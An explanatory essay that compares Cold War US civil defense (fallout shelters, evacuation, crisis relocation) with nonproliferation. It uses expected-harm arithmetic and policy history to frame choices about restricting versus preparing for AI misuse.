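# Nuclear civil defense and nonproliferation as precedents for strategy against AI misuse

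## Preventing attacks and limiting their damage: the basic choice

Civil defense and nonproliferation are two ways of reducing the harm that nuclear weapons can do. Civil defense is meant to protect the population from an attack with measures such as shelters, evacuation, warning and training. Nonproliferation is meant to keep the weapons and the materials for making them from spreading to more states or groups, through treaties, export controls, inspection and security. The United States tried both during the Cold War, but it never paid for much civil defense, and Congress repealed the governing law in 1994. Nonproliferation grew into an international system that still operates.

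A government can spend a dollar on better locks for a building that holds highly enriched uranium, one of the two materials that can fuel a nuclear bomb, or on a basement shelter in a city that a bomb might hit. The locks lower the chance that someone gets a bomb, while the shelter reduces deaths if one goes off. Artificial intelligence presents a similar choice. If a new AI model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, its developer can restrict who uses the model, or the grid's operators can repair the flaws before a comparable model reaches people who would exploit them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner favors repair and preparation over trying to restrict access indefinitely.

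Here, AI misuse means people using AI to carry out deliberate attacks, above all cyberattacks and attacks with biological agents. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misuse from accidents by intent. A criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails is misusing it, while harm that nobody intended counts as an accident. Toner treats AI systems that act outside human control as a separate problem, because societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than people. The nuclear record concerns human attackers, so it is relevant to misuse but offers few lessons about loss of control.

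### Expected harm as a product

An attack does harm only if several things happen in turn. Someone has to try, get hold of the means and carry the attack through, and the damage then depends on what the attack hits. Multiplying these together gives the harm to expect in a year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of getting the means × chance that the attack succeeds × damage if it does

Much of the literature on terrorism uses a shorter version with three terms: threat, vulnerability and consequence. The longer version is more useful here because it has a separate term for acquiring the means of attack, which is what nonproliferation tries to prevent.

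Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, usually by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit them. Denial lowers the chance that an attacker obtains the means of attack; nonproliferation is denial applied to the spread of a weapon or capability. Active defense lowers the chance that an attack succeeds by stopping it on its way, for example by intercepting a missile. Civil defense and consequence management both limit damage and differ mainly in timing. Civil defense shelters people or moves them out of the city before a bomb goes off. Consequence management is the organized response that limits deaths and disruption afterward, such as rescuing survivors, treating burns and restoring the water supply.

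Some measures are hard to classify this way. Repairing software flaws resembles civil defense because thousands of ordinary organizations have to do it before any attack, but in the formula it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues describe a comparable chain for AI, in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used, leading to an initial harm and then a final impact. Restricting a model acts on the early stages. A company worried about fraudulent emails can act on the later stages by making its employees' contact details harder to find, training employees to recognize the emails, and keeping some misleading documents on its servers to make stolen files less useful.

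The formula also shows that the nuclear options were less mutually exclusive than they look. Once the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, its probability of having the means was one, and securing uranium could not lower it. That left deterrence, missile defense and shelters for dealing with the Soviet Union, while nonproliferation dealt with states, and later terrorist groups, that had no bomb. With AI, restriction and repair are both aimed at the same hackers and terrorists, so they compete more directly.

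### A worked example

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, offers one plausible set of numbers for a terrorist bomb and invites readers to substitute their own. He assumes that two groups are capable of nuclear terrorism and that each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group might turn to theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market or a friendly state. Its chance of acquisition is 20 percent, averaged across these routes and weighted by how often a group would choose each. The group then has a 40 percent chance of ending up with a working device and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it, or 28 percent for both. He puts the damage at $4 trillion.

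0.6 × 0.20 × 0.28 × $4 trillion ≈ $134 billion a year

Halving any one of the four factors cuts the expected loss to $67 billion, whether that means reducing attempts to 0.3, the chance of acquisition to 0.10, the chance of success to 0.14, or the damage to $2 trillion. On this arithmetic, a program that halves the chance of acquisition by securing uranium is worth the same as one that saves half of what a bomb would destroy.

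Bunn calculated the probability of at least one attack as 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over a decade. Informed estimates at the time ranged from 1 to 50 percent. No group has detonated a nuclear device in the twenty years since, but by his estimate the chance of that was about even, so it is weak evidence that his estimate was too high.

Measures that reduce risk equally can differ in cost, and Bunn thought guarding nuclear material at its source was the most cost-effective because governments know where it is. Once it has left the building, it could be anywhere. Enough for a bomb fits in a briefcase, and its radiation is weak and hard to detect. A bomb in the heart of a major city would do vast damage however well people had prepared. Bunn still wanted hospitals able to treat large numbers of burn and radiation victims and better plans for sheltering or moving people in the path of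 fallout, but he put prevention first. His ranking rests on facts about uranium and plutonium, so the formula alone doesn't show that it applies to other weapons.

### When the attacker adapts

The equality also assumes that a government can change one factor without changing the others. For natural hazards this is a reasonable approximation. Forecasters used the three-term formula for floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rated the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes as near the state of the art. Even with floods the factors affect each other somewhat, since better levees encourage people to build on the floodplain and so raise the damage when a levee fails. With terrorism this interaction is the main difficulty. An intelligent attacker looks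 for places where vulnerability and consequences are both high, so a change in either changes the threat. The National Research Council accepted the formula as a way of breaking risk into parts but rejected calculating risk by simply multiplying them.

Airport security is the standard example of attackers substituting one kind of attack for another. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, a statistical study of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations. Counting only hijackings would therefore overstate the benefit of metal detectors. Such substitution is common but not inevitable, and criminologists often find that protecting one target also reduces crime at others nearby.

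Preparing for damage involves the same guesswork. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows this with two imaginary attack plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of working and plan B a 60 percent chance, and the attacker has the resources for only one. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender hasn't prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the death toll of either to 200,000.

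Based on multiplication alone, the defender would expect the attacker to choose B and would spend all the money preparing for it. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. Four times in ten it would not, and he switches to A. Heavy preparation against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Light preparation against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), because it still helps when the attacker switches. The defender's probabilities were correct, but they didn't account for what the attacker could learn before acting.

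Attackers sometimes adapt in ways that help the defender. Bunn considers security upgrades that halve the success rate of thefts and cut black-market purchases by 40 percent. If the poorer odds also discourage a fifth of all attempts, the ten-year probability of an attack drops from 29 to 14 percent, compared with about 17 percent if they discourage none. But he warns that a determined group might instead recruit more people and buy better weapons, and that nobody knows the upper limit of what it could bring.

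How well a measure works depends largely on whether the attacker has a substitute. A group that cannot hijack an airliner can kidnap a diplomat instead. A group that cannot get uranium or plutonium may turn to another kind of weapon, but it has no other way to get a nuclear one. The material is a chokepoint, an input that attackers need and only a few suppliers control. People still disagree about whether AI has a chokepoint like this. Substitution also matters for measures that limit damage. Shelters in one city may lead an attacker to target another, whereas hospital capacity that can serve any city is harder to get around.

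### What nuclear weapons are and do

Every nuclear explosive requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. Friess, Kütt and colleagues write in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that most power reactors run on fuel enriched to up to 5 percent, that uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent, and that weapon designers usually want more than 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant then has to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

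A nuclear weapon needs only a tiny fraction of the material the world holds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), reports that the world held about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 metric tons of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, enough for tens of thousands of bombs.

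An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be far more powerful. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The largest American hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, yielded about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much. The distance at which blast destroys buildings grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys buildings ten times as far away, across an area a hundred times as large.

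Blast and heat do most of the immediate damage. The blast wave knocks down buildings, and the flash burns exposed skin and starts fires. The explosion also gives off penetrating radiation in the first minute, but with large weapons this kills mainly people whom the blast and heat would have killed anyway. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil and debris, which mix with the radioactive remains of the bomb. This fallout drifts downwind and settles over the following hours, sometimes hundreds of kilometers away.

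Of a nuclear explosion's effects, fallout leaves people the most time to act. The particles take a while to arrive, and thick layers of earth or concrete absorb much of their radiation. The radiation also falls roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. A family outside the blast zone can therefore greatly reduce its exposure by staying behind thick walls for several days. Surviving close to the explosion takes a far stronger and more expensive structure.

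### From 1945 to 1994

The United States first tried to prevent an arms race altogether. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes the Baruch Plan as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. It went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed because the Soviet Union opposed it. The United States turned to civil defense once the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history written for the federal emergency agency, dates the permanent program from December 1950 and judges that it was still "marginal" after three decades. He mainly criticizes presidents and Congress for their indifference and the small budgets that resulted. Nonproliferation efforts moved slowly at first and then quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the first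 list of controlled exports and a common set of supplier guidelines all came within ten years of one another.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1950 | The permanent US civil defense program begins |
| 1952 | The United States tests its first hydrogen device |
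| 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes Atoms for Peace, a program to share civilian nuclear technology |
| 1957 | The IAEA begins work |
| 1961 | President Kennedy moves civil defense to the Defense Department, which starts a national fallout shelter program |
| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature |
| 1970 | The NPT enters into force with 46 member states |
| 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit missile defenses |
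| 1974 | India tests a nuclear device; the IAEA publishes a "trigger list" of exports that require its safeguards, the checks by which it verifies that nuclear material does not go to weapons |
| 1978 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, gives the IAEA its common guidelines |
| 1979 | The new Federal Emergency Management Agency takes over civil defense |
| 1994 | Congress repeals the Federal Civil Defense Act |

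## Fallout shelters in the United States

Most American fallout shelters were ordinary basements and the inner rooms of large buildings. Federal surveyors found them, marked them with signs and stocked about half of them with food and water. The civil defense agency had no authority to build public shelters. Congress gave all of civil defense about $1.7 billion between 1951 and 1970, roughly 2 percent of what it gave the military in 1970 alone.

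### How a shelter works

Fallout shelters protect people mainly from gamma rays, the most dangerous radiation that fallout gives off. Engineers rate a shelter by its protection factor, the dose a person would receive outdoors divided by the dose inside. According to the General Accounting Office's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971), the basement of a small two- or three-story building typically rates about 40 if none of its walls are exposed, which means people inside receive about a fortieth of the outdoor dose. The middle of a partly exposed basement in a taller building typically rates about 100, and a subbasement about 5,000.

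For roughly the first six months, the decay of fallout follows a simple rule:

dose rate at hour t = dose rate at hour 1 × t^(−1.2)

Seven to the power 1.2 is about ten, hence the tenfold drop for every sevenfold increase in time. Adding up the rate from hour 1 to hour t gives the total dose:

total dose = 5 × dose rate at hour 1 × (1 − t^(−0.2))

If the radiation rate one hour after the blast is 1,000 roentgens an hour, someone who stayed outdoors for the next two weeks would receive about 3,400 roentgens in total, because the rate falls as the fallout decays. (A roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure, and people receive about ten in a lifetime from natural sources.) The General Accounting Office treats 1,000 roentgens over a few days as certain death and anything above 300 as a cause of sickness and possibly death. A shelter with a protection factor of 100 would cut the two-week dose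 to about 34 roentgens, and one with a factor of 40 would cut it to about 86.

Nearly half of the outdoor dose arrives in the first six hours of exposure and about two-thirds by the end of the first day, so getting inside quickly matters more than staying for the last few days. After two weeks the rate outdoors has fallen to about one roentgen an hour. A person who then lived in the open for another two weeks would still receive about 200 roentgens, several times the dose from the whole stay in the shelter. In the worst areas people would have had to keep sleeping indoors or clear the fallout away.

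The federal minimum for a public shelter fell from a protection factor of 5,000 in the mid-1950s to 1,000 in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 40 in 1962. Cost was part of the reason, since many more basements met a lower standard. But calculations also showed that a mediocre shelter provides most of the benefit. In one hypothetical attack, 46 percent of the people who lived through the blast and heat would survive the fallout with no shelter. A protection factor of 15 raised that to 90 percent, and a factor of 40 to 97 percent. The General Accounting Office therefore criticized the civil defense agency for refusing to stock shelters rated below 40 in places that had nothing better.

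The protection factor measures only shielding from radiation. A building can also collapse onto its basement, and a fire can fill the basement with heat and smoke. In 1971 the auditors found no federal program, apart from research, to protect people from blast or heat. This was a serious gap because the best basements were downtown, where an attack was likely. Major cities had 2.5 shelter spaces per resident, while small towns and rural areas had fewer than 0.4. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014), Representative Martha Griffiths of Michigan complained that if the bombs fell at night, the downtown shelters would save only drunks, some hospital patients and perhaps the night shift at the newspapers.

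### Truman's requests and the self-help doctrine

The first plans were for blast shelters, because the public and most officials did not yet know how far fallout could spread. In 1951 the new Federal Civil Defense Administration asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million to start a shelter program in likely target cities, and received $31.75 million. Over three years President Truman approved requests for more than $1.5 billion, and Congress appropriated about $150 million.

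*American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (Blanchard, 1986), a history by a federal civil defense planner, puts part of the blame on the agency. Its first director, Millard Caldwell, told Congress that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion. He had invented the figure on the spot, and nobody intended to ask for that much, but opponents kept citing it to argue that a few million dollars would be wasted. Agency officials could not say what the $250 million they requested would buy or how many lives it would save, and they asked for the same sum again in each of the next two years.

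The appropriations committees also disagreed about who should be responsible for civil defense. The Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 gave the main responsibility to states and local governments, and leading members of the House committee thought the federal government should only plan, train and advise. This became the doctrine of self-help, under which families and communities would protect themselves and the federal government would tell them how. President Eisenhower largely agreed. Scouts handed out millions of handbooks on first aid, warning signals and home shelters, and by 1970 more than 12 million people had taken a federal course in "medical self-help."

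Relying on local effort had some lasting value. Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, notes that local civil defense groups also trained volunteers for floods, fires and hurricanes, and that this usefulness made the program easier to accept. But shelters for the whole population need a great deal of concrete and cost far more than organizing volunteers.

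### The Gaither report and Eisenhower's refusal

An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 showed that lethal fallout could cover thousands of square miles. The Eisenhower administration continued to plan for evacuating cities for a time, but by Eisenhower's second term the civil defense agency had instead proposed a national shelter system costing $32 billion. Eisenhower asked an outside panel to study the proposal. The panel, first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, delivered its report to the National Security Council on November 7, 1957, about a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

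The report was secret until 1973. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints it. The panel gave top priority to protecting American bombers from surprise attack and building more missiles, at $19 billion over five years. Fallout shelters for everyone were the next priority, at about $25 billion. In the panel's middle case, with 2,500 megatons hitting both cities and military bases, about half the population would be casualties without shelters. Fallout shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties, and the panel found no other defense likely to save more lives for the money.

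The panel advised against building blast shelters yet. They would have added $20 to $30 billion to the cost, and people have to be inside them before the bomb goes off, whereas fallout takes one to five hours to arrive. The panel also expected any shelter to become less useful over time. It warned that from the 1970s on, an attack that got through might kill nearly everyone in the cities even if they were in blast shelters.

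Leo Hoegh, by then the head of civil defense, argued for the program at a council meeting in January 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records him saying that shelters would cost about $125 a person, the price of a year's car insurance, and might save 50 million people. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that a country could not easily keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at once, and that "burrowing into the ground" would weaken the threat of retaliation that prevented war. Allies who could not afford shelters would suspect the United States of retreating into a fortress. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy preferred to spend the money on offensive weapons and air defense. He also doubted that city taxpayers would pay for a program that left the cities exposed. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy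 Commission said the Soviet Union might strike before the shelters were ready.

The council declined to start the kind of program the panel wanted. Blanchard attributes Eisenhower's refusal mainly to his wish for balanced budgets and calmer relations with the Soviet Union. The budget office projected a five-year deficit of $19 billion if the government added shelters to the panel's top priorities. But the council's decision describes cost as "only one, but not the determining, element," and the president's chief economist told the meeting that the country could afford the program. The official record doesn't prove motive, but deterrence, allies and public reaction took up much of the discussion and seem to have counted for at least as much as the budget. The council did accept the "concept" of fallout shelter, and a national plan soon afterward told states and localities to create a shelter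 system with federal advice, which in practice meant self-help again.

### Kennedy's program and its decline

President Kennedy asked Congress for a national shelter program in May 1961. In July, during a crisis over Berlin, he said in a speech that he hoped to let every citizen know what to do in an attack. Congress gave him all of the $207.6 million he requested, the first time since the war that it had fully funded a civil defense request. The money paid for a survey of existing buildings and for supplies.

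The speech also set off a rush to build private shelters. Forty manufacturers sold them, some for more than $4,000, and a Chicago suburbanite told *Time* that he would mount a machine gun at the hatch to keep his neighbors out. Kennedy came to regret stirring up the issue. No president had supported self-help more strongly, yet the country had only about 200,000 home shelters in 1965, or one for every 266 households, according to an estimate reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

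The survey of public buildings did much better. By one count, 104 million spaces had been identified and 9 million stocked in 1963. Blanchard puts the figures for that November, when Kennedy was killed, at 110 million and 14 million. The 110 million spaces identified were more than twice what planners had expected. To create new spaces, Kennedy wanted to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to build shelters that could hold at least 50 people. Edward Hébert, who chaired the House subcommittee that heard the bill in 1963, was skeptical at first but ended up lobbying for it. The House passed it that September.

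The money was another matter. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee on civil defense appropriations, thought people were safer outdoors during a bombing than in a shelter, and that corner drugstores already held all the medical supplies the country needed. A month after the House vote he announced, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." (Congress had a shelter of its own by then, a secret bunker beside a West Virginia resort hotel, though most members did not know about it.)

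Senator Henry Jackson would not move the shelter bill without a clear sign that President Johnson wanted it. Steuart Pittman, the head of civil defense, spent the hours before the subcommittee's March 1964 meeting phoning the White House to try to get one. He did not get one, and Jackson shelved the bill. The public explanation was that shelters should wait for a decision on missile defense. Pittman resigned within days, and budget requests soon shrank along with appropriations.

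| Fiscal year | President's request ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 207.6 | 207.6 |
| 1963 | 756.9 | 128.0 |
| 1964 | 346.8 | 111.6 |
| 1965 | 358.0 | 105.2 |
| 1966 | 193.9 | 106.9 |
| 1967 | 133.4 | 102.1 |
| 1968 | 111.0 | 86.1 |
| 1969 | 76.8 | 60.5 |
| 1970 | 76.6 | 70.6 |

These figures come from the General Accounting Office. Over the nine years, Congress granted 43 percent of what presidents requested. The Defense Department told the auditors that the executive branch had started asking for less because of the cuts, and that the Vietnam War had left less money for everything else in its budget. The number of usable shelters still rose, because labeling a basement cost little and the civil defense agency was still distributing supplies it had bought in the early 1960s. By June 1970 the agency had located 195 million spaces and stocked 103 million. In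 1972 a successor agency stopped marking and stocking shelters, leaving both to be done in a future crisis.

### Lives saved and what they cost

The official estimates made shelters look like a bargain. Government analysts modeled an attack in 1975 on military forces, cities and industry. With no shelters, 104 million of 226 million Americans would die, about half of them from fallout. Analysts credited the shelters that existed in January 1969 with saving 18 to 30 million of those lives, depending on the assumptions. The auditors' report also sets out what larger programs would achieve:

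| Program | Population sheltered | Lives saved (millions) | Total cost ($ million) | Average cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters located by January 1969 | 40% | 26 | 639 | $25 |
| Surveys continued to 1975 | 54% | 30 | 995 | $33 |
| The same, plus ventilation kits for basements | 68% | 41 | 1,059 | $26 |
| The same, plus subsidies for shelters in new buildings | 86% | 49 | 2,166 | $44 |
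| The same, plus specially built fallout shelters | 100% | 55 | 4,686 | $85 |
| Subsidies as above, plus blast protection in the 100 largest cities | 86% | 56 | 5,684 | $102 |

These are averages, and the cost per life saved varies widely between steps. Ventilation kits, which let more people breathe in the same basement, would save another 11 million lives for $64 million, or about $6 each. Subsidies would save another 8 million at about $140 each, and special fallout shelters a further 6 million at $420 each. Adding blast protection to the subsidy program would cost about $500 per additional life saved. The civil defense agency could not get the money even for the ventilation kits, the cheapest step.

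These costs per life saved assume that the attack happens. If the chance of such an attack over the life of the program was one in a hundred, the expected cost per life saved was a hundred times higher, about $600 for the kits and $50,000 for blast protection. Even $50,000, which is more than $400,000 in today's money, is far below the $10 million or more that American regulators now consider worth spending to prevent one death.

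The arithmetic favors shelters, but several of its assumptions are doubtful. The baseline assumed a missile defense that the United States did not yet have. The model held the attack fixed, although the Soviet Union could have responded to shelters by adding weapons or aiming them differently. It also counted everyone who survived the blast and fallout as saved, regardless of what happened to them afterward.

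### Insurance and its critics

Kennedy justified shelters as insurance in case deterrence failed. He told Congress that only the power to retaliate could deter an attack, and that civil defense was neither needed for deterrence nor a substitute for it. But deterrence depends on rational decisions, and a war might still start through an irrational act, a miscalculation or an accident.

Representative Chet Holifield of California, whose subcommittee had been investigating civil defense since 1955, wanted a larger program than Kennedy's. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), which came out of his hearings, welcomes Kennedy's plan as a first step and predicts that informed citizens would not settle for "very limited insurance coverage." The strategist Herman Kahn led the panel of experts at those hearings. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he had argued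 that a war that killed 10 million people and one that killed 100 million would be very different catastrophes, and that preparation could help determine which one a country suffered.

Vice President Nixon had taken the opposite view at the 1958 council meeting. He argued that if 40 million people would die with shelters and 60 million without them, the United States would be finished either way, so it should spend its limited resources on preventing an attack. Eisenhower agreed that talk of recovery after losses on that scale was pointless and thought rebuilding might take a century or two. But he allowed that shelters could help if air defenses first reduced the damage to a manageable level.

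The dispute with Kahn was mostly about what happens after people leave the shelters, and neither side had much evidence. The Gaither panel believed that survivors could "pull through," but only if the country had stockpiled six to twelve months of essentials and protected its factories for drugs and fuel. It admitted that far too little was known about how an economy would recover. A shelter program without those stockpiles was a weaker policy than the one the panel had in mind, but that does not make Nixon's conclusion right, because twenty million lives are worth a great deal even in a ruined country.

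Other critics thought shelters would make war more likely. Holifield's committee called this the "too effective" argument, to distinguish it from the "futility school," which held that shelters would not work. Peace and religious groups told Congress in 1963 and 1964 that civil defense was a step toward nuclear war. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's 1976 foreword to the Gaither report describes a similar criticism from strategists, that shelters undermine deterrence by suggesting that a government is willing to fight a nuclear war. The American program was too small to test either the "too effective" or the futility objection. A person could consistently hold both, since shelters that would fail in a war might still make leaders bolder or an enemy more nervous.

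The argument that shelters were insurance also did not settle how much to spend on them. Blanchard points out that officials used it to support both Kennedy's large requests and the much smaller ones of the 1970s.

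## Evacuation planning and the crisis relocation program

Evacuation costs far less than shelter because most people can leave in their own cars on roads that already exist. In 1956 researchers working for the Army estimated that an evacuation program for 170 American cities would have direct costs of at most $50 million, compared with $6 billion to $33 billion for shelters. But evacuation protects only people who leave before the attack and find cover from fallout where they end up. The United States planned for it twice, first in the 1950s, when cities could expect a few hours' warning at best, and again from the mid-1970s, when planners counted on several days.

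### Leaving by car in the 1950s

The cube-root rule implies that a 10-megaton bomb destroys buildings almost nine times as far away as the Hiroshima bomb did. Blanchard attributes the shift to evacuation to Val Peterson, who ran the civil defense agency for most of Eisenhower's presidency. After learning the effects of the first American hydrogen explosion, Peterson decided that the cities were doomed in a nuclear attack and that their residents would have to leave.

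Fallout undercut this policy almost immediately because it could reach evacuees on the road, far from any explosion. One plan called for trenches along the highways, which people would cover with tarpaper. In March 1955 Peterson told senators that every citizen should build an underground shelter "right now." *Civil Defense, 1955* quotes him as saying that "we had all better dig and pray" once intercontinental missiles arrived.

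John Balloch's *Effectiveness of Some Civil Defense Actions in Protecting Urban Populations* (Operations Research Office, 1956) examined whether six cities could be evacuated within the warning time that radar networks would probably give of approaching bombers. Balloch counted the traffic lanes leading out of each city and assumed that each lane would carry 1,000 cars an hour, with five people in every car. Dayton, Ohio, had 350,000 people and 22 lanes, which could carry 110,000 people an hour, so evacuating the city would take a little over three hours.

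| City | Population | Hours to empty | Warning in 1956 (hours) | Warning in 1959 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton | 350,000 | 3.3 | 1.5–2.0 | 2.5–4.0 |
| Washington | 1,700,000 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| St. Louis | 1,400,000 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.5–4.0 |
| Milwaukee | 800,000 | 6.7 | 1.0–2.0 | 2.5–4.0 |
| Boston | 2,200,000 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| San Francisco | 2,000,000 | more than 11 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

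Only Dayton could be evacuated within the likely warning time, and only if that time fell in the upper half of the 1959 range. The evacuation times were also minimums, because in the model everyone drove off as soon as the warning came, with no breakdowns, collisions or parents looking for their children. In three California floods, 70 percent of residents had left home within half an hour of the warning, but only another 15 percent had left by the fourth hour.

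The planned interstate highways ran between cities, but evacuation needed routes from the city center out into the countryside. New roads would also have come too late, because by the time states had passed the laws, bought the land and laid the pavement, the country might already be facing ballistic missiles, which would give at most 15 minutes' warning.

Balloch also considered sending the people of Washington and Baltimore to basements in smaller towns. Frederick, Maryland, a town of 18,000, would have had to take in 349,000 evacuees, about 19 for each resident. The move would have taken 11.5 to 15 hours and created a new target, because a single 10-megaton bomb could kill everyone sheltering in the town. Fallout from attacks on many cities at once might kill all the evacuees, even those from a city that no bomb had hit. Balloch recommended that the government start building underground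 shelters instead.

Evacuation also required many governments to agree. Yoshpe reports Peterson's example of a megaton bomb on Philadelphia. Its blast and fire would affect three states, 11 counties and 39 sizable municipalities, and evacuees would need support up to 100 miles away. A refusal by one state or county could endanger everyone, and the federal agency had authority only to advise and assist. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the national shelter policy of 1958 put home shelters ahead of evacuation.

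### How crisis relocation was supposed to work

The second attempt relied on signs of a growing crisis, which may give a government days or weeks to act, whereas radar detection of bombers can give a city hours. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had planners begin work on "crisis relocation" in the mid-1970s. He argued that the United States should be able to respond in kind if the Soviet Union tried to intimidate it by evacuating Soviet cities, and that moving people would save lives if an attack on American cities looked imminent.

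The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took over the crisis relocation plans in 1979, considered a surprise attack highly unlikely. It reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to evacuate their own cities first, to protect residents from retaliation, and that this would take at least a week and be visible from abroad. That evacuation would be the signal for the president and the state governors to tell Americans to move. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO) review *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), about 145 million people, two-thirds of the population, would then leave some 400 risk areas over three to seven days. These included 63 areas around missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports, and about 250 metropolitan areas.

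Most evacuees would drive to small rural towns. Planners aimed for five arrivals per resident, which would multiply a town's population by six but was far fewer than the 19 in Balloch's example. The Center for Defense Information's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), a critical account, puts the number of host areas at about 2,000, at least 50 miles from the places at risk. Work crews there would pile earth around and on top of some 1.5 million buildings to keep out radiation. Tens of millions of people would not fit in these buildings and would have to build their own shelters from published instructions, which typically called for three to five people working 6 to 18 hours. FEMA asked evacuees to bring tools, building materials and at least two weeks of food and water. Workers in essential industries would commute back to the cities in two shifts.

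An evacuation could fail if it was ordered too late or too early. An attack on crowded roads could kill more people than an attack on a city whose residents had stayed indoors. If no attack came, the host towns would have to keep feeding the evacuees, and nobody knew whether an evacuation could last much more than a month. The president would also have to order it during a crisis, when the Soviet Union might see the emptying of Washington or New York as preparation for a first strike. FEMA made the same inference about a Soviet evacuation.

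### The White House review of 1977–78

President Carter's National Security Council staff reviewed civil defense in a study known as PRM-32, short for Presidential Review Memorandum 32. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist then on the staff, summarized the dispute for Carter's national security adviser before a meeting on August 3, 1978. Huntington, in *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff*, lists four possible policies:

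- **The myth of civil defense.** Civil defense would be ineffective, and the government should stop implying otherwise.
- **Insurance.** The government should keep to its existing policy of modest protection, without regard to what the Soviet Union does.
- **Equivalent survivability.** About the same share of leaders, people and the economy should survive in the United States as in the Soviet Union.
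- **Equivalent program.** The United States should largely copy the Soviet program, at about $2 billion a year.

Huntington favored equivalent survivability, a concept his staff had devised. He expected the State Department and the budget office to prefer insurance, and nearly everyone else except the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to agree with him. His reasons were partly bureaucratic. He warned that without a stated policy, the budget office would cut the money later and the new emergency agency would shift its focus to natural disasters.

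Among the programs the review compared, 2a and 2b would have kept spending at the current level of about $140 million a year, or $700 million over five years. Both would have produced evacuation plans by the 1980s, but the plans would have needed about a year of emergency preparation before they could be carried out. Program 3 would have cost $1,625 million over five years and cut that preparation to one or two weeks. Huntington considered this essential because the Soviet Union could not be relied on to give a year's notice of a crisis such as another Berlin blockade. Two larger programs would have built shelters, one over twenty years and the other over five, but he thought neither was politically feasible.

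An estimated 35 to 65 percent of Americans would survive the immediate effects of a major nuclear exchange in the mid-1980s under the existing program, and 60 to 90 percent would survive under Program 3. Huntington used the midpoints of these ranges, 50 and 75 percent, to calculate that Program 3 would result in 55 million additional survivors. The program cost $925 million more than current spending, or about $17 per additional survivor. If the chance of such a war was one in a hundred, as in the earlier shelter example, the expected cost was about $1,700 per additional survivor.

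Those estimates assumed about a week's warning, the successful evacuation of 80 percent of people in the urban and industrial target areas, and an attacker who did not aim at the evacuees. The review also estimated what would happen if the attacker did aim at people:

| Americans surviving the immediate effects | Attacker does not target people | Attacker targets people |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 35–65% | 25–40% |
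| Evacuated | 60–90% | 50–70% |

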